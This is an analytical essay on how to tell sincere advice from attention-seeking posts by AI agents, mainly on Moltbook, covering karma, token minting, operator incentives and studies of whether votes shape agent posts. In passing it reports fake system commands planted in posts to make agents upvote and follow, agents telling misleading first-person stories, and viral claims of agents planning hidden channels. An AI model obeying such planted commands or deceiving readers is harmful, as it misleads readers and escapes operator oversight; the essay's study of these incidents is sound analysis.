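# Telling sincere advice by AI agents from posts written to attract attention

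## What is an AI agent doing when it posts advice, and when is the advice sincere?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as posting, over many steps without a person approving each one. Since the start of 2026, large numbers of agents have posted online under their own account names. They share tips on configuring software, warn about security holes, recommend tools and write reflections on memory and identity. They post on sites built for people and on sites built for agents, the best known of which is Moltbook.

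Much of what AI agents post is advice, and how far a reader should rely on it depends partly on why it was posted. Here, advice is sincere when the poster offers it expecting it to help the reader, and truthfully states its grounds and any interest behind it. Engagement-seeking content is chosen because the poster expects it to attract votes, replies, followers or clicks, whether or not it helps the reader. Engagement bait, the crudest kind, asks for or provokes a reaction and offers little else. The difference between sincere and engagement-seeking advice from a human lies in the adviser's intentions, but identifying the difference for an agent requires knowing how agents come to post.

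### How a post comes about

The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. On the site, which resembles Reddit, agents post in topic communities called submolts, comment in threads, and vote posts and comments up or down. The votes count toward an account's running score, called karma. People may read but are not supposed to post. Meta bought the site on 10 March 2026, and it is still running. In early June it claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which some 207,000 had a verified human owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026) reports about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments.

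Most Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that Peter Steinberger first released in November 2025. It runs on the computer of the agent's operator, the person or organisation that sets up the agent, gives it instructions and can tell it to post. OpenClaw sends text to a language model and carries out the actions that the model's replies call for. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined in the site's first days. The operator sent the agent a link to an instruction file, a text file that a platform or operator writes for agents to follow. The agent registered an account and sent back a claim link, and the operator proved ownership with a post on X. Following the same file, the agent also added an entry to its periodic task list to fetch and follow another file from Moltbook's server if four hours had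 passed since its last visit.

A timer called the heartbeat wakes an agent at intervals to run that task list. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to establish that the site shortened the interval to 30 minutes on 5 February. At each visit the agent checked the feed and might also comment or post. The site itself did not pay agents for this. Its files encouraged them with lines such as "be the friend who shows up", and Zerhoudi and colleagues think the agents complied because language models generally follow the instructions they are given.

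*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (Dube, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the input to one representative agent. The model produced each post or comment in a single run over one assembled text. That text began with OpenClaw's general instructions (about 9,600 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one) and descriptions of the available tools (about 8,000). Next came the agent's own files, its Moltbook activity, and about 500 tokens of directives newly fetched from Moltbook. The fixed material totaled roughly 25,300 tokens, so a 200-token post that the agent might reply to made up less than 0.8% of the input. Most of the input was therefore in place before any other agent's post was added. However, length is a poor measure of influence, since one short post can determine what a reply is about, and the proportions will differ for agents with longer persona or memory files.

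Some of the agent's own files set its persona, meaning the character, role and interests that its profile or instructions declare. In OpenClaw these are mainly SOUL.md and IDENTITY.md, where Dube and colleagues found lines such as "Have opinions" and "You're becoming someone". *Phase 2*, a setup guide by it-huset, quotes another line from SOUL.md: "Be genuinely helpful, not performatively helpful." An agent with that file on Moltbook therefore had an instruction to help from the file and an instruction to "prioritise engagement over creation" from the site, which meant replying and voting in preference to starting new posts. An agent following the site's instruction would be active whether or not it had anything useful to add, though it would not have to seek karma.

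OpenClaw has since changed how it schedules these runs. In May 2026 its *Heartbeat* page still described a periodic run, by default every 30 minutes or every hour, with an optional checklist in a file called HEARTBEAT.md. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*, scheduled checks are now ordinary automation jobs and the program no longer reads that file. A new installation gets one check every 30 minutes, which reports to the owner. Anyone who wants an agent to visit Moltbook on a schedule would now put the visit in such a job. On Moltbook and other sites, a timer or a person still starts the run, standing instructions fill most of the input, and the model writes. A site built for people usually supplies no checklist for agents, so the reason for posting has to come from the operator or from the model's training.

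### Sincerity as saying what one believes

On the most familiar account in the philosophy of assertion, sincere speakers say what they believe. Bernard Williams accordingly defined lying as asserting something one believes to be false, with the intention of deceiving the hearer about it. James Mahon, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, treats this as the most commonly accepted definition among those that avoid certain standard difficulties, but warns that no definition is universally accepted. One difficulty is whether a lie must be false, since a person who tries to deceive but says something true by mistake has arguably still lied.

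A speaker can also believe what they say and still be insincere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief and Assertion* gives the example of someone who truthfully reports that a certain car was outside a neighbour's house last night, to make the hearer infer something false. Advice offers many chances to mislead in this way. For example, a post can list three real advantages of a tool and let readers wrongly assume that the author has no stake in it.

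Williams's account is hard to apply to an agent. It relies heavily on the psychological notions of belief and intention, as Teichmann (2023) observes in *Assertion, Lying and the Norm of Truth*, and it is disputed whether a language model has either. It is also unclear whether the belief that matters would be the model's, the persona's or the operator's. The same model can post as a cautious accountant under one username and as an excitable crypto trader under another, and recommend opposite things. Readers also cannot simply rely on what the agent says about its own state of mind. Dube and colleagues quote an agent that wondered whether it found something fascinating or was only matching the pattern of fascination, and ended "I genuinely can't tell". They trace the passage to persona files that describe the agent as a being with experiences. Their explanation rests on the similarity between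 the wording of the files and the wording of the posts, but it is enough to make such statements weak evidence about anything inside the model.

Harry Frankfurt's essay "On Bullshit" (1986) offers a category that seems more suitable. Frankfurt's liar keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas the bullshitter doesn't care what is true and says whatever serves his purpose. Some agent posts may fit this description, since a language model will write a fluent paragraph about an experience that never happened. But agents also run commands, read the error messages and report the results, and a report would have been different if the command had failed. Unlike bullshit, such a post depends on the facts, and one can check this without deciding whether the agent "cares" about anything.

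Even if someone proved that models have beliefs, a model could still make a sincere assertion without giving sincere advice. A car dealer may fully believe that a car is good and still recommend it for the commission. The dealer's assertion is sincere, but whether the advice is sincere depends on why the dealer recommended that car rather than another.

### Sincerity as being chosen for the reader's use

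The other account starts from that question. On this view, advice is sincere if its usefulness to the reader explains why the agent posted it rather than something else. People reason the same way about what hearts and can openers are for. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood kept hearts in existence, and this doesn't require a heart to have a plan. An agent's intent can likewise mean the purpose that its instructions, operator or training gave the post, without implying anything about consciousness.

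Selection happens at several points. Developers train a model on judgments of which answers are better, which makes some kinds of answer more likely. An operator writes instructions and revises them after seeing what the agent posts. A platform supplies a checklist and a score. The agent may discard a draft because a step in its instructions rules it out. At each point, a researcher can, at least in principle, change one thing and see how the posts change.

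Moltbook unintentionally ran a test of this kind around 1 March 2026, when it redesigned its checklist and added a rule against posting "just because it's been a while". Zerhoudi and colleagues measured about 33,900 posts a day before the change and about 17,600 after it. They attribute the drop to the new rule, but the redesign changed other steps at the same time, the data cover only four days after it, and there was no comparison group, so it is uncertain how much of the drop the rule caused. If their interpretation is right, many of the earlier posts appeared because the timer had run out and the checklist allowed a post. Those posts may have contained usable tips, but usefulness would not be the reason they were posted, whether or not the agents believed what they wrote.

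The same study suggests that instructions explain only part of how agents post. Posting volume and spam changed when Moltbook edited its files, but a flattering tone and a uniform vocabulary persisted through every edit. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute both to the underlying models. A flattering tone may therefore come from training and be weak evidence of what an operator wanted.

The account is incomplete in three ways. First, usefulness is hard to observe, so whoever chooses between answers tends to rely on a stand-in such as a rater's approval, a vote or a thank-you. Training on a stand-in can favour answers that *seem* helpful, and the account doesn't clearly settle whether a post that results from such training is sincere. Second, the levels can conflict, as when a model trained to help runs under an operator's instruction to sell. Third, explaining posts by what usually gets chosen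 works better for a stream of posts than for a single post, which may be an accident.

It also fails to rule out deception. A well-meaning agent could invent a disaster ("I lost a month of notes") because frightened readers take backups more seriously. Even if the post helps readers as intended, it deceives them. Sincere advice therefore has to meet the second half of the definition, taken from the literature on lying, which requires the agent to state its grounds and interests truthfully. This half can also be tested without assuming that the agent has beliefs, by checking whether its logs contain the loss and whether its operator sells the product. Neither half covers the way a human friend takes responsibility for advice and can feel ashamed when it turns out badly. An agent that discards its working context after each run has no obvious counterpart to that, so a reader who wants someone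 answerable has to look to the operator.

### Four separate questions

Discussion of agents' posts often conflates four questions: whether an AI wrote the words, whether the agent chose to post this content at this moment without a person ordering it, whether the content is true, and whether it was meant to help. The table uses a hypothetical tip about fixing a software fault to show that the answers are independent. In each row after the first, only one answer changes.

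| Case | AI wrote it | Agent's own doing | True | Meant to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent solves the fault and, at its next scheduled check, posts the fix for others | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent finds the fix in a manual and posts the human author's paragraph word for word | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The operator orders the agent to write up the fix and post it for others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
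| The agent posts the fix for others, but it no longer works in the current version | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent posts the fix because its standing instructions are to collect votes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Real cases show that people can easily mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. The question of who wrote a post has received the most attention. Within a week of Moltbook's launch, a reporter had posted there by hand, using the same commands that agents use. The site later added a puzzle to keep people out, but anyone can pass it by giving it to a model. Other sites, such as the forum 1F916, do not try to keep people out. Rheingold (2026) drew attention in August to 1F916, where human visitors can read on the front page that nothing stops them from posting by hand. A person who does so may be offering excellent advice. Proof that a human typed a post is a reason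 to leave it out of a study of agents, but it does not establish whether the post was meant to help.

An account name is also weak evidence of who wrote a post. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* revealed at the end of January 2026 that a misconfigured database let outsiders post as any agent on the site. Moltbook fixed the flaw, but someone other than the agent or its operator may have written posts from those days. More often, the question is whether the operator prompted the post, and the timing of the account's activity can help answer it.

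Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* discusses an agent's story about something that had supposedly happened the year before, when the software the agent ran on barely existed. The story looked made up, and other agents on the site doubted it too. Then one of them pointed to a Reddit post in which the agent's human had told the same story months earlier. The event was apparently real, but the agent had misleadingly told it in the first person. Knowing that the story was true doesn't tell us why the agent posted it.

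A post can also be meant both to help readers and to attract attention. Among much that he called "science fiction slop", Willison picked out a post in which an agent explained how it had gained remote control of an Android phone. The post included a note on security and a link to a setup guide, which Willison found really useful. The guide was on a page under the name of the agent's operator, so the post also brought the operator attention. Nothing suggests that anyone planned this, but nothing in the post could rule it out. In mixed cases, it is more informative to ask which purpose would have prevailed if the two had conflicted, which here means asking whether the agent would have linked to a better guide by a stranger.

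### One post under three instructions

Suppose an agent posts this on Moltbook about Larder, a tool invented for this example: "If your disk fails, you lose your memory files. Copy them to a private repository every night, but leave out your keys. Larder does this in one command."

The first two sentences are sound. An OpenClaw agent keeps its operating instructions, persona and notes as text files in one folder. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends backing up that folder to a private repository with Git, a standard free program for tracking versions of files, and keeping passwords and keys out of the repository. An agent that reads the advice could use it at once, but it would have to act during the same run or write the tip into a file because, as Dube and colleagues point out, what an agent reads in the feed does not automatically enter its lasting memory.

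Suppose the agent has one of three standing instructions: to post whatever would save other agents trouble, to raise its karma, or to bring customers to Larder, which its operator sells. The same model could write the same three sentences in each case, because backups are useful, a warning about lost memory is likely to be popular among agents, and such a warning is also a natural place to sell a backup tool. When all three instructions lead to the same post, its wording doesn't show which one the agent was following.

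Bayes's rule makes the point exact. For the purposes of helping and selling,

odds of selling after reading = odds of selling before × P(text | selling) ÷ P(text | helping).

If both instructions make the text equally likely, the fraction is 1, and a reader learns nothing about the post's purpose from its text. This is roughly true of the two sentences on backups. The sentence on Larder is different. Suppose 90% of agents with the selling instruction would name the tool in such a post, compared with 5% of agents with the helping instruction, most of which would mention Git or no tool at all. The fraction is then 18. A reader who initially supposed that one such post in ten came from a seller (odds of 1 to 9) would now put the odds at 2 to 1. These numbers are made up, and the result depends heavily on the 5%. If Larder were good and widely known, many helpful agents would name it too, and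 the reader would have much less reason for suspicion. Wording that either kind of agent could produce can therefore make one purpose more likely without proving it.

The three agents would act differently if circumstances changed. If Larder began to corrupt files, the helpful agent would warn against it once it learned of the problem. The karma-seeking agent might post the same warning if warnings drew votes, and would drop the subject of backups when they no longer did. The selling agent would keep naming Larder. A reader who sees only one post can't observe these differences. This matters because OpenClaw advises operators to treat the folder as private memory, and a dishonest seller's backup tool would receive all of it.

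An agent's instructions also don't settle by themselves whether its advice is sincere. If the helpful agent adds "I have used Larder for a week" when it has never run the program, its advice rests on a false claim, however kind its purpose. If the selling agent adds "my operator makes Larder", the reader at least knows about the interest and can discount for it. The operator may even have built Larder because it believes, correctly, that agents need it. The disclosure would then be honest and the tool good, but the agent would have recommended Larder anyway.

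## Who gains when an agent's post attracts attention?

If the post about Larder drew a large audience, the agent's karma would rise and its operator might find customers. Moltbook could point to more activity on its site, and someone who shared a screenshot of the post elsewhere might gain followers. Some of these gains depend on the advice being good, while others only require people to see it. Who stands to gain should affect how likely a reader thinks the advice is to be sincere before reading it, but it doesn't establish why the agent posted.

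### Karma and visibility

A high karma score brings visibility, because Moltbook's feeds rank posts by their votes. Agents with more karma also tend to have more followers. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.43 between karma and followers, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between number of posts and followers was only 0.25. The study interprets the link between karma and followers as a sign that agents follow accounts with a good record, but it could also arise if agents gained followers first and those followers then voted for their posts.

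Most agents collect very little karma. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 53.9% of posts received no upvotes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that half of the roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma had a score of about 5 or less, while the highest score exceeded 14 million. A score matters to an agent only if its instructions or training make it pursue one, so karma mostly benefits whoever wants the account seen.

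The best-known attempt to collect votes openly came from an account called SelfOrigin. Its post contained no advice; it announced that it would get a lot of upvotes and reach first place in the site's general community, and apologised for tricking agents into upvoting. Spinner and Illingworth, in *We sent an undercover agent to lurk on Moltbook*, recorded 26,729 upvotes, 124 downvotes and 1,955 comments. They argue that the post worked because agents are optimised to engage with confident, direct claims, but they did not test this. A model may also have treated the prediction as an instruction, and a post near the top of the feed gets more votes because more agents see it.

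Some of the votes may not have been real either. Spinner and Illingworth mention posts from the same days about a flaw in the voting system that allowed manipulation. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, no post had more than 7,858 upvotes, so either Moltbook later removed votes or their data missed this post. The post's downvotes equaled 0.5% of its upvotes, close to the site-wide figure of about 0.6%, so their small number means little.

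Spinner and Illingworth's own agent, MoltbookLurker, was much more modest. It read popular and new posts, used a Claude model to extract their themes, published a summary and upvoted the posts named in it. A footer disclosed the upvotes. Spinner gave the agent the ability to upvote because he was disappointed that no other agents were responding. He also started planning an engagement strategy with several sock puppets, meaning accounts that secretly belong to one person. The article's subtitle mentions karma farming, but Spinner abandoned this more serious version before it began, so the episode is little evidence of how well karma farming works. It shows that an operator with nothing to sell can be tempted to fake an audience just to get a response.

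In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) traced 5,295 posts with the slogan "Karma for Karma" to two accounts, which published 4,999 of them in one minute on 31 January. The same accounts posted another 1,884 messages containing fake system commands meant to make agents upvote and follow. 10a Labs thinks one operator probably controlled both accounts. Moltbook had not yet introduced its puzzle for keeping people out. 10a Labs did not measure how many votes the campaigns won.

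### Operators with something to sell

Many operators benefit from karma because it brings readers to something they are promoting. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranked accounts by betweenness, a measure of how often an account lies on the shortest path between two others in a network. The first and third accounts promoted FinallyOffline, a culture publication. The second, eudaemon_0, offered to connect agents securely through a service called ClaudeConnect. Lower-ranked profiles advertised a tool for using Moltbook, a tipping service and help with launching tokens. However, betweenness does not measure sales, and these accounts may have become central partly by commenting a lot.

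Tokens, here meaning tradable units of cryptocurrency, offered a more direct way to turn attention into money. On launchpads such as Clawnch, an agent could create a token and collect fees when people traded it. The Defiant's *Base AI Agent Ecosystem Surges as AI Social Platform Moltbook Goes Viral* reports that by 3 February Clawnch had launched more than 8,600 tokens and agents had earned over $1.3 million in fees, an average of about $151 per token. Most tokens probably earned much less, because a few popular ones usually attract most of the trading. An agent's operator generally controls the computer it runs on, so the operator can often access money paid to the agent.

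An operator can also profit from a token they didn't plan. Austin Griffith of the Ethereum Foundation created an agent with its own crypto wallet, and someone else launched a token called CLAWD and directed all its trading fees to that agent. Griffith said that neither he nor the agent had launched it. A reader who concluded that the agent's posts existed to promote the token would have been wrong about who started the promotion, but the agent would still have gained from more trading.

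The token most closely associated with Moltbook was MOLT, a memecoin (a token people trade mainly because of a joke or trend). CoinDesk (2026) reported that it had risen more than 7,000% by 30 January. New tokens often start at a price close to zero, so the percentage is a poor measure of how much money changed hands. The total value of all MOLT tokens peaked at $93 million, and was $25.7 million on 3 February, according to The Defiant. CertiK reported that it briefly rose 260% to $12 million around the time Meta bought Moltbook in March, then fell 35%. Zerion's *Moltbook Price (MOLT)* later showed a total value of about $1 million, roughly 99% below the peak.

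These totals are a price multiplied by the number of tokens, not sums anyone received. If the holders had all tried to sell at the peak, the price would have collapsed. Early sellers could still make a large profit, and anyone entitled to trading fees earned money whether the price rose or fell. People who bought at the peak and held on lost almost all the money they had put in. The attention had brought these buyers in, and the gains to others came largely from their losses.

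### Posts that need no audience

Agents wrote the largest flood of posts on Moltbook to claim tokens, not to attract attention. They used MBC-20, a system that outside developers adapted from one for Bitcoin. An agent claims tokens by publishing a short line of code that gives the system, the operation, the token and the amount, for example 100 units of CLAW. A separate website reads these posts and credits the tokens to the account that posted them. An agent with a linked wallet can then claim them as tradable tokens.

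Feng and colleagues found that such posts made up 57.2% of the 1,044,201 posts in their dataset, which runs to the end of February. On 9 February alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of the day's posts. In *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, Ayan (2026) classifies 62.8% of about 2.19 million posts up to 29 March as token operations, a somewhat wider category that also includes wallet registrations and commands for launching new tokens. By March, most of the site's daily posts were ordinary text again.

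Only 8.2% of the token posts received any comment, compared with 61.3% of the others, but the people running the accounts gained from posting whether or not anyone read the posts. By the definition used here, these posts are neither sincere advice nor engagement-seeking, so they belong in a separate category. Researchers who count them as failed attempts to get attention will misjudge what most agents on the site were doing. Ayan found that fewer than 4% of posting agents published both token operations and ordinary text.

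A few operators may have been responsible for much of the minting. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found the same line of code 2,411 times under 136 agent names and treats this as coordinated manipulation. The repetition alone is weak evidence, because anyone claiming the same amount of the same token must post the same line. Groups of related account names also turned up in the study's other analyses of suspicious behaviour, which is stronger evidence.

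The flood also hurt other users. Feng and colleagues collected 886 posts that discussed it in communities unrelated to tokens, and 305 were complaints, including one about a feed that was "90% JSON blobs". An agent with useful advice would have had to compete with that material for a place in the feed.

### The platform and the people who share screenshots

Advertisers pay for human attention, as *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) points out, so a site where only agents read the posts would have no audience to sell to them. But people also came to Moltbook to watch. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said millions had visited, a figure DL News' *What is Moltbook?* could not verify. The site's account on X had 217,000 followers in early February. Six weeks after the launch, Meta bought the company for an undisclosed sum.

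It is hard to tell how much any kind of post contributed to that sale. The site's published totals were large, but token operations made up most of the posts, and The Defiant cites a security firm's finding that a single bot had registered more than 500,000 accounts. Such activity could help a platform look successful even when nobody benefited from reading it. The platform may also have gained directly from tokens. CoinDesk mentions reports that Moltbook's X account had claimed fees from a second token, named MOLTBOOK. DL News and The Defiant could not establish whether the site's team had any connection to MOLT.

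Much of the human audience saw Moltbook through screenshots on other sites. The most alarming appeared to show agents planning to communicate where people could not follow them. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, investigated the three most viral screenshots on this theme. Stewart said that two were "linked to human accounts marketing AI messaging apps" and that the third showed a post that didn't exist (quoted in Live Science's *What is Moltbook?*). *No, AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall on Moltbook* (Brown, 2026) adds that one of the first two, a proposal for agents to have their own language, came from a bot whose owner was marketing an app for messages between AIs.

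The link to the products makes a commercial motive plausible, since a post about agents needing private channels is good publicity for an app that provides them, but it doesn't prove that the owners ordered the posts. An agent whose instructions described its owner's app might have raised the subject without being asked. In The Verge's *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots*, Stewart said only that people seemed to have written or at least directed some of the viral posts. Three screenshots picked because they had spread widely also can't show how common such marketing was on the site.

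Whether an agent had written the post made little difference to the people who shared the screenshots. A fabricated post could attract as many views as a real one, and someone posting on X could gain followers without having an account on Moltbook. Newspapers also attracted readers with the story. Brown quotes a *New York Post* headline, "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall."

### When sites built for people pay for posts

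On sites built for people, an agent's operator can earn money from attention without having their own product or token. From late 2024, apps such as Kaito paid people in crypto to post on X, a business known as InfoFi. The Defiant's *The Year of Slop* blames these payments for the AI-generated posts that came to dominate crypto discussion there. On 15 January 2026, X banned apps that pay users to post and cut off their access to its systems. The Block's *Kaito token plummets after X revises API policies* (2026) quotes X's head of product, Nikita Bier, who complained of "AI slop & reply spam" and expected improvement "once the bots realize they're not getting paid anymore".

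Bier's explanation is plausible, but there is little public evidence of the effect's size. Coinspeaker's *X Bans InfoFi Apps as Kaito Sunsets Yaps, Pivots to Creator Platform* reports 7.75 million automated crypto posts on 9 January, an increase of 1,224%, which implies an earlier level of about 585,000. It attributes the increase to the reward apps, but they had been paying for more than a year by then, so their existence doesn't explain why the number jumped that day. Automated accounts also include simple scripts that publish prepared text, which are not agents in the sense used here.

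The ban did not end payment for reach. Critics quoted in CoinCentral's *X Bans Reward-Based Posting As Users Welcome Cleanup Of Reply Spam* pointed out that X still pays creators according to the engagement they get from premium users. Kaito replaced its rewards with a marketing service that also covers YouTube and TikTok. An operator who had run an agent for InfoFi rewards therefore still had reasons to seek views. But because X's payments depend on premium users, operators have less to gain from making their own free accounts reply to each other.

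Agents can also try to buy engagement from people. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examined a marketplace where agents post paid tasks for humans and found five tasks that sought engagement on social media. Three came from an account that automatically posted follow-and-comment giveaways. One of the researchers applied for such a task, followed the Instagram page as instructed and sent a screenshot as proof. The buyer gained a follower but never accepted the application or paid.

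### What a posting agent has to earn

Whether such schemes are worthwhile depends on what an agent costs to run. Dube and colleagues counted about 25,300 text tokens of input. An agent that read that many every 30 minutes would use 48 × 25,300, or about 1.2 million, a day. At *p* dollars per million tokens, this would cost about 1.2*p* dollars a day, ignoring the text that the model writes and any discount for repeated input.

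The table compares this cost with the $151 average fee from a Clawnch token and with the income from a hypothetical site that pays $1 per thousand views. The model prices are also hypothetical, chosen to show how strongly the answer depends on them.

| Price per million text tokens | Cost per day | Days that $151 would cover | Views needed per day at $1 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $0.36 | 414 | about 360 |
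| $3 | $3.64 | 41 | about 3,600 |
| $15 | $18.22 | 8 | about 18,200 |

At the middle price, an agent would need about 3,600 paid views a day, which is a lot for an unknown account. If the site paid ten cents per thousand views, the agent would need 36,000 a day. An operator could cut the cost by running the agent less often or giving it a shorter input, and could spread the risk by running many accounts in the hope that one became popular.

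Minting is much easier to justify financially, because a script can publish the same line of code thousands of times without calling a language model. Each post costs almost nothing, so even nearly worthless tokens can cover it. This may help explain why token operations outnumbered ordinary posts. Launching a token also costs little compared with the average fee of $151. At $3 per million text tokens, one run of the agent costs about 8 cents, so that fee would pay for roughly 2,000 runs.

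The low cost of producing posts could harm readers even if few operators make much money. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that agents can pursue views and engagement more effectively than people, and so crowd out authentic contributions. Readers then have to work harder to tell real advice from imitations, while the platform's engagement figures appear to improve. The argument is theoretical, and the calculation above suggests it applies most strongly where posts are almost free to produce or where one success can pay for many failures.

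### Curious operators and useful sellers

Many operators probably earn nothing from their agents and don't expect to. Nearly 40% of the agents that wrote ordinary text on Moltbook posted exactly once, according to Ayan. This looks more like people trying something new than running a business, although some may have planned to make money and given up. The writer of Astral Codex Ten had a copy of Claude join in to check whether the site's posts were trivially made up. The title of a 2026 study of how people keep their agents' posts novel, *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, is a quotation that also suggests curiosity.

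Some agents in that study also described their posts as a break from commercial work. One said Moltbook was for "things I can't put in a tourism post about a noodle shop". If that is accurate, the agent wrote promotional posts elsewhere and used Moltbook for other writing. An agent's commercial account elsewhere is therefore a reason to check whether its post promotes a product, but doesn't show that it does.

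Posts that attract attention can also be useful. When Astral Codex Ten surveyed the site, the most upvoted post described a workmanlike coding task. In 10a Labs' sample of posts with more than 50 comments, those on supply-chain security (dangers in shared code) averaged 51 upvotes, while those on the ethics and governance of autonomous agents averaged 6. A few very popular posts may have raised the security average, but an agent that wanted upvotes would have had some reason to write about security.

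A seller's advice can be good for similar reasons. Someone who charges a monthly fee for a backup tool loses customers if the tool fails, and so has a reason to explain backups correctly. A person who collects a fee on every trade in a token gets paid even if the buyers lose their money. Both have a financial interest to disclose, but the first has more to lose from giving bad advice. Even so, a seller with a good product has little reason to mention that a free one would do.

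## Do agents write differently when attention is rewarded?

The language model behind an agent doesn't change while the agent posts, so upvotes on earlier posts affect later ones only if they appear in the text the model reads or someone uses them to train a new version. Rewarding attention could change what an agent writes in three ways. The agent may read its own vote counts and write more of what did well. A platform or operator may instruct the agent to post things that draw attention. Or a developer may have trained the model on people's approval before the agent had an account.

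These explanations predict different things. If agents respond to votes, their posts should change after the votes arrive, and should change more than those of similar agents that got none. If their instructions are responsible, posts should change when someone edits those instructions, regardless of votes. The effects of training should already appear in an agent's first post, and on any site where it runs the same model.

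### Do agents respond to their votes?

To see whether agents responded to votes, Feng and colleagues compared what each agent wrote before and after its most upvoted post in their month of Moltbook data. They measured how well a post fitted the agent's persona with a small model that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. They used these numbers to compute the cosine similarity between the post and the agent's profile description, where 1 means the closest possible match and 0 means no relation. The comparison covered 9,214 agents with a description of at least 50 characters, at least three posts and at least one post with a positive score.

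After their most upvoted post, 71.0% of these agents wrote posts that were less similar to their personas. Mean similarity fell from 0.345 to 0.256, and agents with higher-scoring top posts were more likely to drift. Feng and colleagues conclude that social rewards pull agents away from their stated identities. If so, a reader would have reason to worry about an agent that describes itself as a security adviser but has just written a popular post about something else.

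However, posts written after an agent's greatest success are also later posts, and agents moved away from their personas over time anyway. Among agents active for at least a week, the average similarity between their personas and everything they had written so far, including comments, fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Because this is a running average, the similarity of the newest items must have fallen further. If the agents wrote equal amounts each day and the decline was steady, items from the seventh day alone would have averaged about 0.443, a fall of 13% in a week, whether or not the agents had received any votes.

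Token claims, which made up more than half of the posts in the dataset, may account for another part of the drop, because each is a line of code that resembles hardly any persona. An agent that started claiming tokens after its best post would appear to drift even if its ordinary writing stayed the same. Feng and colleagues' stated selection rules for this comparison do not exclude token claims. These posts could matter a great deal in a sample of 9,214, even though Ayan found that fewer than 4% of posting agents published both kinds of post. Four percent of the roughly 121,000 post authors in Zerhoudi and colleagues' data would be about 4,800 agents.

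The dividing point is also a problem, because Feng and colleagues picked each agent's top post after all the votes were in. If agents tend to begin by introducing themselves, their first posts would resemble their profiles, and similarity would fall after almost any later date. Dividing each agent's posts at a random point would show whether the drop is just as large. A comparison with similar agents whose posts went unrewarded would be a better test, but the analysis lacks one. The greater drift among highly upvoted agents is the best evidence that votes have an effect, but those agents may also have joined earlier or posted more.

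The agents also probably did not have much of a persona to drift from. When Feng and colleagues paired posts and comments with the descriptions of randomly chosen agents, the median similarity was 0.4907, well above the before-and-after figures of 0.345 and 0.256. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the random pairs consisted mostly of comments and the before-and-after figures cover only posts. Still, they provide no evidence that these agents' posts followed their personas closely before the votes came. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that most descriptions were short taglines, and that 97.9% of agents never posted in a community matching theirs. If an agent described as a "helpful AI assistant" starts writing about disk failures, its similarity score can fall without its advice becoming less sincere.

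Feng and colleagues also report that agents posted more after a success. Their measure is the share of an agent's posts that came after its top post, and they treat anything above 50% as a sign of increased activity. But even if votes have no effect, the expected share depends on how many posts there are. If an agent has *n* posts and each is equally likely to be the top one, an average of (*n* − 1)/2 posts come after it, so

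expected share = (*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*.

This gives 25% for an agent with two posts, 33% for three and 45% for ten. The observed average share fell from about 60% among the agents with the most karma to about 35% among those with a karma of 5. Below that, it fluctuated widely. The 35% figure is close to what agents with three or four posts would show by chance.

Only agents with higher karma exceeded 50%, and even they may not have sped up. An agent that posts twice a day for 30 days and has its greatest success on day ten makes two-thirds of its posts afterwards without speeding up. Early successes were also likely on Moltbook, because later posts faced much more competition for attention. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, the share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% around 5 February.

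*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes a more direct test, which compares each agent's next set of posts with its earlier posts that did well and those that did badly. If an agent learns from votes or comments, its new posts should move closer to the successful ones. On average, they moved no closer to either group, and the results largely overlapped with what chance would produce. The study concludes that what agents write depends on the underlying model or the initial prompt, and that feedback has negligible influence.

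Both sets of measurements could be correct, since agents can drift from their profiles for reasons unrelated to votes. But the second test is better evidence on whether votes affect content, because it compares each agent's popular posts with its own unpopular ones. A few agents may still respond to votes, for example because their operators told them to record their scores and imitate their best posts. A randomised experiment could settle this by giving some agents' posts a few extra upvotes and comparing what those agents and the others wrote next.

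### What upvotes measure

Upvotes were only weakly related to the content of posts, which may be another reason agents failed to learn from them. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.063 between a post's word count and its upvotes, and of 0.018 between including a link and upvotes. In a linear model, word count accounts for only about 0.4% of the variation in upvotes. The number of comments had a stronger correlation with upvotes, at 0.317, and accounts for about 10% of the variation. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute this to the extra visibility that early votes bring.

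Length is a crude measure of quality, since a correct two-line fix can be more useful than an essay. A few posts with thousands of upvotes can also dominate a correlation and hide a pattern among the rest. By another measure in the same study, longer posts did much better, with 84.8% of posts of at least 500 words drawing some engagement, compared with 16.6% of posts of ten words or fewer. Many of the shortest posts were probably token claims, which gave other agents nothing to discuss.

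Other findings are stronger evidence that votes did not select for quality. Most comments (97.3%) received no upvotes, so a reply that corrected bad advice would rarely stand out. Agents cast only 1,084 downvotes on 6.7 million comments. Zerhoudi and colleagues also used an automated method to label posts and comments as toxic, manipulative or malicious. The ten accounts with the most such material had received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. Some of the labels are surely wrong, but if votes selected for quality, these accounts would be unlikely to have 368 upvotes for every downvote.

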